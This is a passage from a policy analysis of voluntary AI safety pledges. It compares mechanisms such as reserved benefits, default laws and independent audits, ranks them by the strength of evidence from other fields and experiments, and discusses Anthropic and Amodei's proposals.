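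Some safety practices also help companies recruit. Amodei says many people join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then often become more interested in the practice, which he calls a "race to the top". This is his own account, and the effect is probably stronger for practices that recruits can see than for secret tests of an unreleased model.

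All of these benefits depend on a high enough standard. If a company can qualify by doing what it already does, the government rewards a pledge that doesn't change the company's behavior. Liability protection is especially risky because a company that met a weak standard could face less legal pressure to be careful than it did before signing.

The government may also use its buying power for other ends, as the Pentagon did when it threatened Anthropic's contract over restrictions on military use. Insurers have a narrower interest in preventing expensive accidents. But they have little past data for pricing a catastrophe, and they may exclude the largest losses, which matter most here.

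### A law that applies if the pledge falls short

Legislators could pass a law now that would apply only if companies failed to meet a stated standard by a certain date. Companies could avoid the law by meeting the standard voluntarily. The European car makers' emissions agreement had no such law behind it, so the European Union had to pass a new one after the car makers missed their target.

A default law would change the bargaining in the model by Maxwell and colleagues. In the earlier numerical example, a pledge of 4 units of testing was enough to prevent a law requiring 8. If the legislature had already made 8 units the default, a pledge of 4 wouldn't be enough, and the public wouldn't need to start a campaign.

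Europe's AI rules have some of this structure, because the AI Act's duties apply even to companies that refuse to sign the code of practice. In the United States, Amodei wants legislation on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and the pace of development. He describes Anthropic's recent measures as voluntary first steps towards such a framework. His proposal would bind every frontier developer from the start, whereas a default law would exempt those that met the standard voluntarily.

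Legislators would also need a clear test of failure. The car makers had a target in grams of carbon dioxide, but AI safety has no comparable unit. The test could instead rely on easily checked facts. For example, Congress could apply an audit requirement to any signatory of the White House accord that had not hired its auditor by the agreed date. This test would not detect a superficial audit.

The default also has to be stricter than the pledge, or companies have no reason to avoid it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* notes that writing the accord's four layers into law would make them binding but still let each company set its own pace. A future law is also a credible threat only if companies expect it to take effect. After the repeated delays to the European Union's deforestation law, companies may reasonably put their effort into lobbying for another postponement.

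### How strong the evidence is

No one has isolated the effect of any of these mechanisms on AI pledges, so this ranking relies mainly on evidence from other fields and from laboratory experiments. It reflects how strong the evidence is that each mechanism deepens commitments, not how easy it would be to introduce.

| Rank | Mechanism | Best evidence for it | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
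| 1 | Reserved benefits | Trade measures and funding helped bring almost every country into the Montreal Protocol, and retailers gave timber companies a reason to seek certification | CFCs had substitutes, and few AI buyers ask for a safety pledge |
| 2 | Matching commitments | Contributions roughly doubled in Auckland when both players had to accept the pledges | The players could see every contribution and weren't in a race |
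| 3 | Default law | Companies cut toxic releases more when the threat of regulation grew | The evidence concerns threats of regulation in general, not laws with a built-in trigger |
| 4 | Independent audit | Assigned auditors in Gujarat reported more truthfully, and factories polluted less | Responsible Care's audits had no detectable effect on emissions or accidents |
| 5 | List of changes | Itemised explanations identified more changes in Zhu's small sample | Nobody has shown that better disclosure makes companies promise more |
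| 6 | Fixed reviews with a rule against weakening | Contributions rose from round to round under the ratchet | They started so low that the average was no higher than without it, and the Paris Agreement's 2030 targets have barely moved |

Matching commitments could arguably rank first, because experiments tested them by randomly assigning players to the rules, which was impossible with countries in the Montreal Protocol. But the protocol worked for decades with large industries at stake, while the students in the experiments played for small sums.

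Audits rank fourth because they mainly show whether a company kept its promise, rather than getting it to promise more. But some of the higher-ranked mechanisms need them. A government can't reserve benefits for companies that comply unless it knows which ones do, and developer B can't safely match developer A's safeguard unless it can check that A has adopted it.
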